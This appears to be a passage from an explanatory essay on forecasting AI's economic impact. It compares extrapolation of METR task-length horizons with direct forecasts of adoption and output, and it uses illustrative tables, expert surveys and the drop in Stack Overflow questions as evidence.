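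A working month is about two doublings beyond the 40-hour horizon that METR measured in the autumn, so the distance from the data isn't a serious problem. The date when the horizon reaches a month is less certain. It would be around April 2027 at METR's latest pace and November 2028 on the slower of the two lines in *The Customer Is the Builder*, and a curve that levels off might never reach a month. If the work needs 80% success, the date moves to between September 2028 and August 2030.

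Even the earliest 80% date depends on heavy investment. If training compute has to keep growing 4.5-fold a year, the largest training run in September 2028 would use about 16 times as much compute as today's. A forecaster who doubts that developers will pay for this should choose a later date.

So far, the claim could be roughly right about software tasks, but it is much weaker for office work. Naam found that the 80% horizon in OpenAI's company data was about 33 times shorter than the one he derived from benchmarks. If the same gap applied at 50% success, a one-month benchmark horizon would be about five hours at work. The model would then succeed on about 73% of one-hour tasks instead of 96%, and someone would have to find the failures.

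In *How close is AI to taking my job*, an Epoch AI researcher counts a task from his own job as done only if he would want to use the result. One of the tasks is to rebuild the web page for GATE, which has more than forty adjustable parameters. He stresses that his estimates don't mean he expects to lose his job by early 2029.

A horizon also doesn't show how much of the office's time AI could save. Suppose a payroll department has 20 kinds of task and AI can do 15 of them. If those 15 take only 30% of the staff's hours, AI can do 75% of the kinds of task but only 30% of the work. The remaining hours may go to phone calls about missing payments, which a benchmark of payroll calculations wouldn't include.

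The next table uses illustrative inputs to show how much the result depends on what happens after the benchmark. The calculation applies the speed-up formula to each firm that uses AI. It assumes that firms are the same size, labour is their only cost, and they use every saved hour to produce more.

| Hours AI covers | Speed at those hours | Firms using AI | Extra output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 times | 20% | 2% |
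| 20% | 10 times | 20% | 4% |
| 20% | 2 times | 60% | 7% |
| 60% | 2 times | 20% | 9% |
| 40% | 4 times | 40% | 17% |
| 60% | 10 times | 60% | 70% |

In the top row, a firm that uses AI needs 90% of its old hours for the same work, so it can produce 11% more. A fifth of firms use AI, so the overall gain is about 2%. In the bottom row, a firm that uses AI needs 46% of its old hours, so it can produce 117% more. Three fifths of firms use it, so the overall gain is 70%. The same benchmark trend is compatible with both rows because it doesn't directly measure any of the three inputs.

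The share of hours matters most. Raising it from 20% to 60% adds more to the top row than a fivefold increase in speed or a threefold increase in adoption. Lowering it from 60% to 20% would cut the bottom row from 70% to 13%. A forecaster with limited time should find out how people in the occupation spend their hours before refining the estimate of when a model's horizon reaches a month.

These figures describe office output, which is only part of the economy. Suppose office work makes up 40% of all work, the country needs office and other work in fixed proportions, and people can move freely to wherever they are needed. The 70% gain in office output then raises national output by about 20%, and the 2% gain raises it by about 0.9%. If people can't move, national output rises less.

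The final check is how well such forecasts have done before. Forecasts from lines fitted to METR's time horizons have mostly been too low. Nobody has a comparable record for predicting hours covered or output from a time horizon. Sarma and colleagues similarly say that too few forecasts of artificial general intelligence have come due to judge which methods are accurate. A version of the claim that would pass these checks is that the best models will probably reach 50% success on month-long software tasks between 2027 and late 2028, and that the effect on office output could be anywhere from very small to very large.

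### Forecasting revenue, adoption or output directly

A forecaster can also skip the benchmark and predict an economic quantity, such as AI revenue, the share of firms using AI, or the hours it saves. For example, if 30% of a country's employees use AI and each saves two hours of a 40-hour week, the country saves 1.5% of its working hours. This estimate already reflects the models' mistakes, the time people spend checking AI output, and the firms that haven't adopted AI. It can still be wrong if people misjudge how much time they save, or if they don't use the saved time to produce more.

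Asking experts to predict growth is another direct method. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists on average saw a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost every freelance programming job that takes an experienced person five days. Yet the median forecast for economic growth was 2.5% a year, only slightly above the 2.0% that official and private forecasters typically expect over the medium term.

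In the survey, AI counted as having a capability only if it was as cheap and reliable as people are today, so the forecasts assume that much of the problem of reliability is solved. Even so, in the rapid-progress scenario, where AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, the median economist predicted growth of 3.5% a year. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, gives an 80% interval of 1.0% to 7.0% for 2050 in that scenario. The economists pointed to slow adoption, the years it takes to build power plants and data centres, and the decades that earlier technologies needed to raise productivity.

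The survey therefore gives far lower growth than GATE, but this doesn't show that the economists are right. Their reasons rely on the history of technologies that didn't do most mental work, and their first forecasts, for 2030, can't be checked yet. They may be too cautious if AI quickly takes over the tasks that remain bottlenecks. GATE, however, has already overestimated investment by a wide margin.

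A direct forecast can fail badly when a new technology arrives. The number of questions on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other, fell by 36.7% between 2017 and 2022. Extending that decline would have predicted about 77,000 questions a month by September 2026, but the actual number was 986. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. These figures alone can't show how much of the drop it caused, but nobody could have predicted such a large drop from the website's own history.

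Direct forecasts are usually better for the next year or two if there are several years of data and AI is already doing the work in question. A finance ministry forecasting next year's tax revenue should start from recent growth, adoption and wages, because a sudden rise in benchmark scores will take time to affect them. Extending capability trends is more useful for longer forecasts and for work that AI is only beginning to do. In these cases, an economic series may still be flat, as it would be if AI were never going to succeed at the work. Capability trends can also give earlier warning of a change that would make the direct forecast wrong.

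The two methods work well together if the forecaster decides in advance what would change her mind. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing forecasts that assume slow progress if AI can complete several-week software projects on its own, or if it automates more than half of AI research. For economic forecasts, similar signals could come from a particular occupation. The student considering five years of accountancy training could look at how many trainees firms are hiring now and how often practising accountants accept AI's work without changes. If the acceptance rate rises from 50% to 90% while she is deciding, steady hiring over the past few years becomes much weaker evidence that she will find a job when she qualifies.
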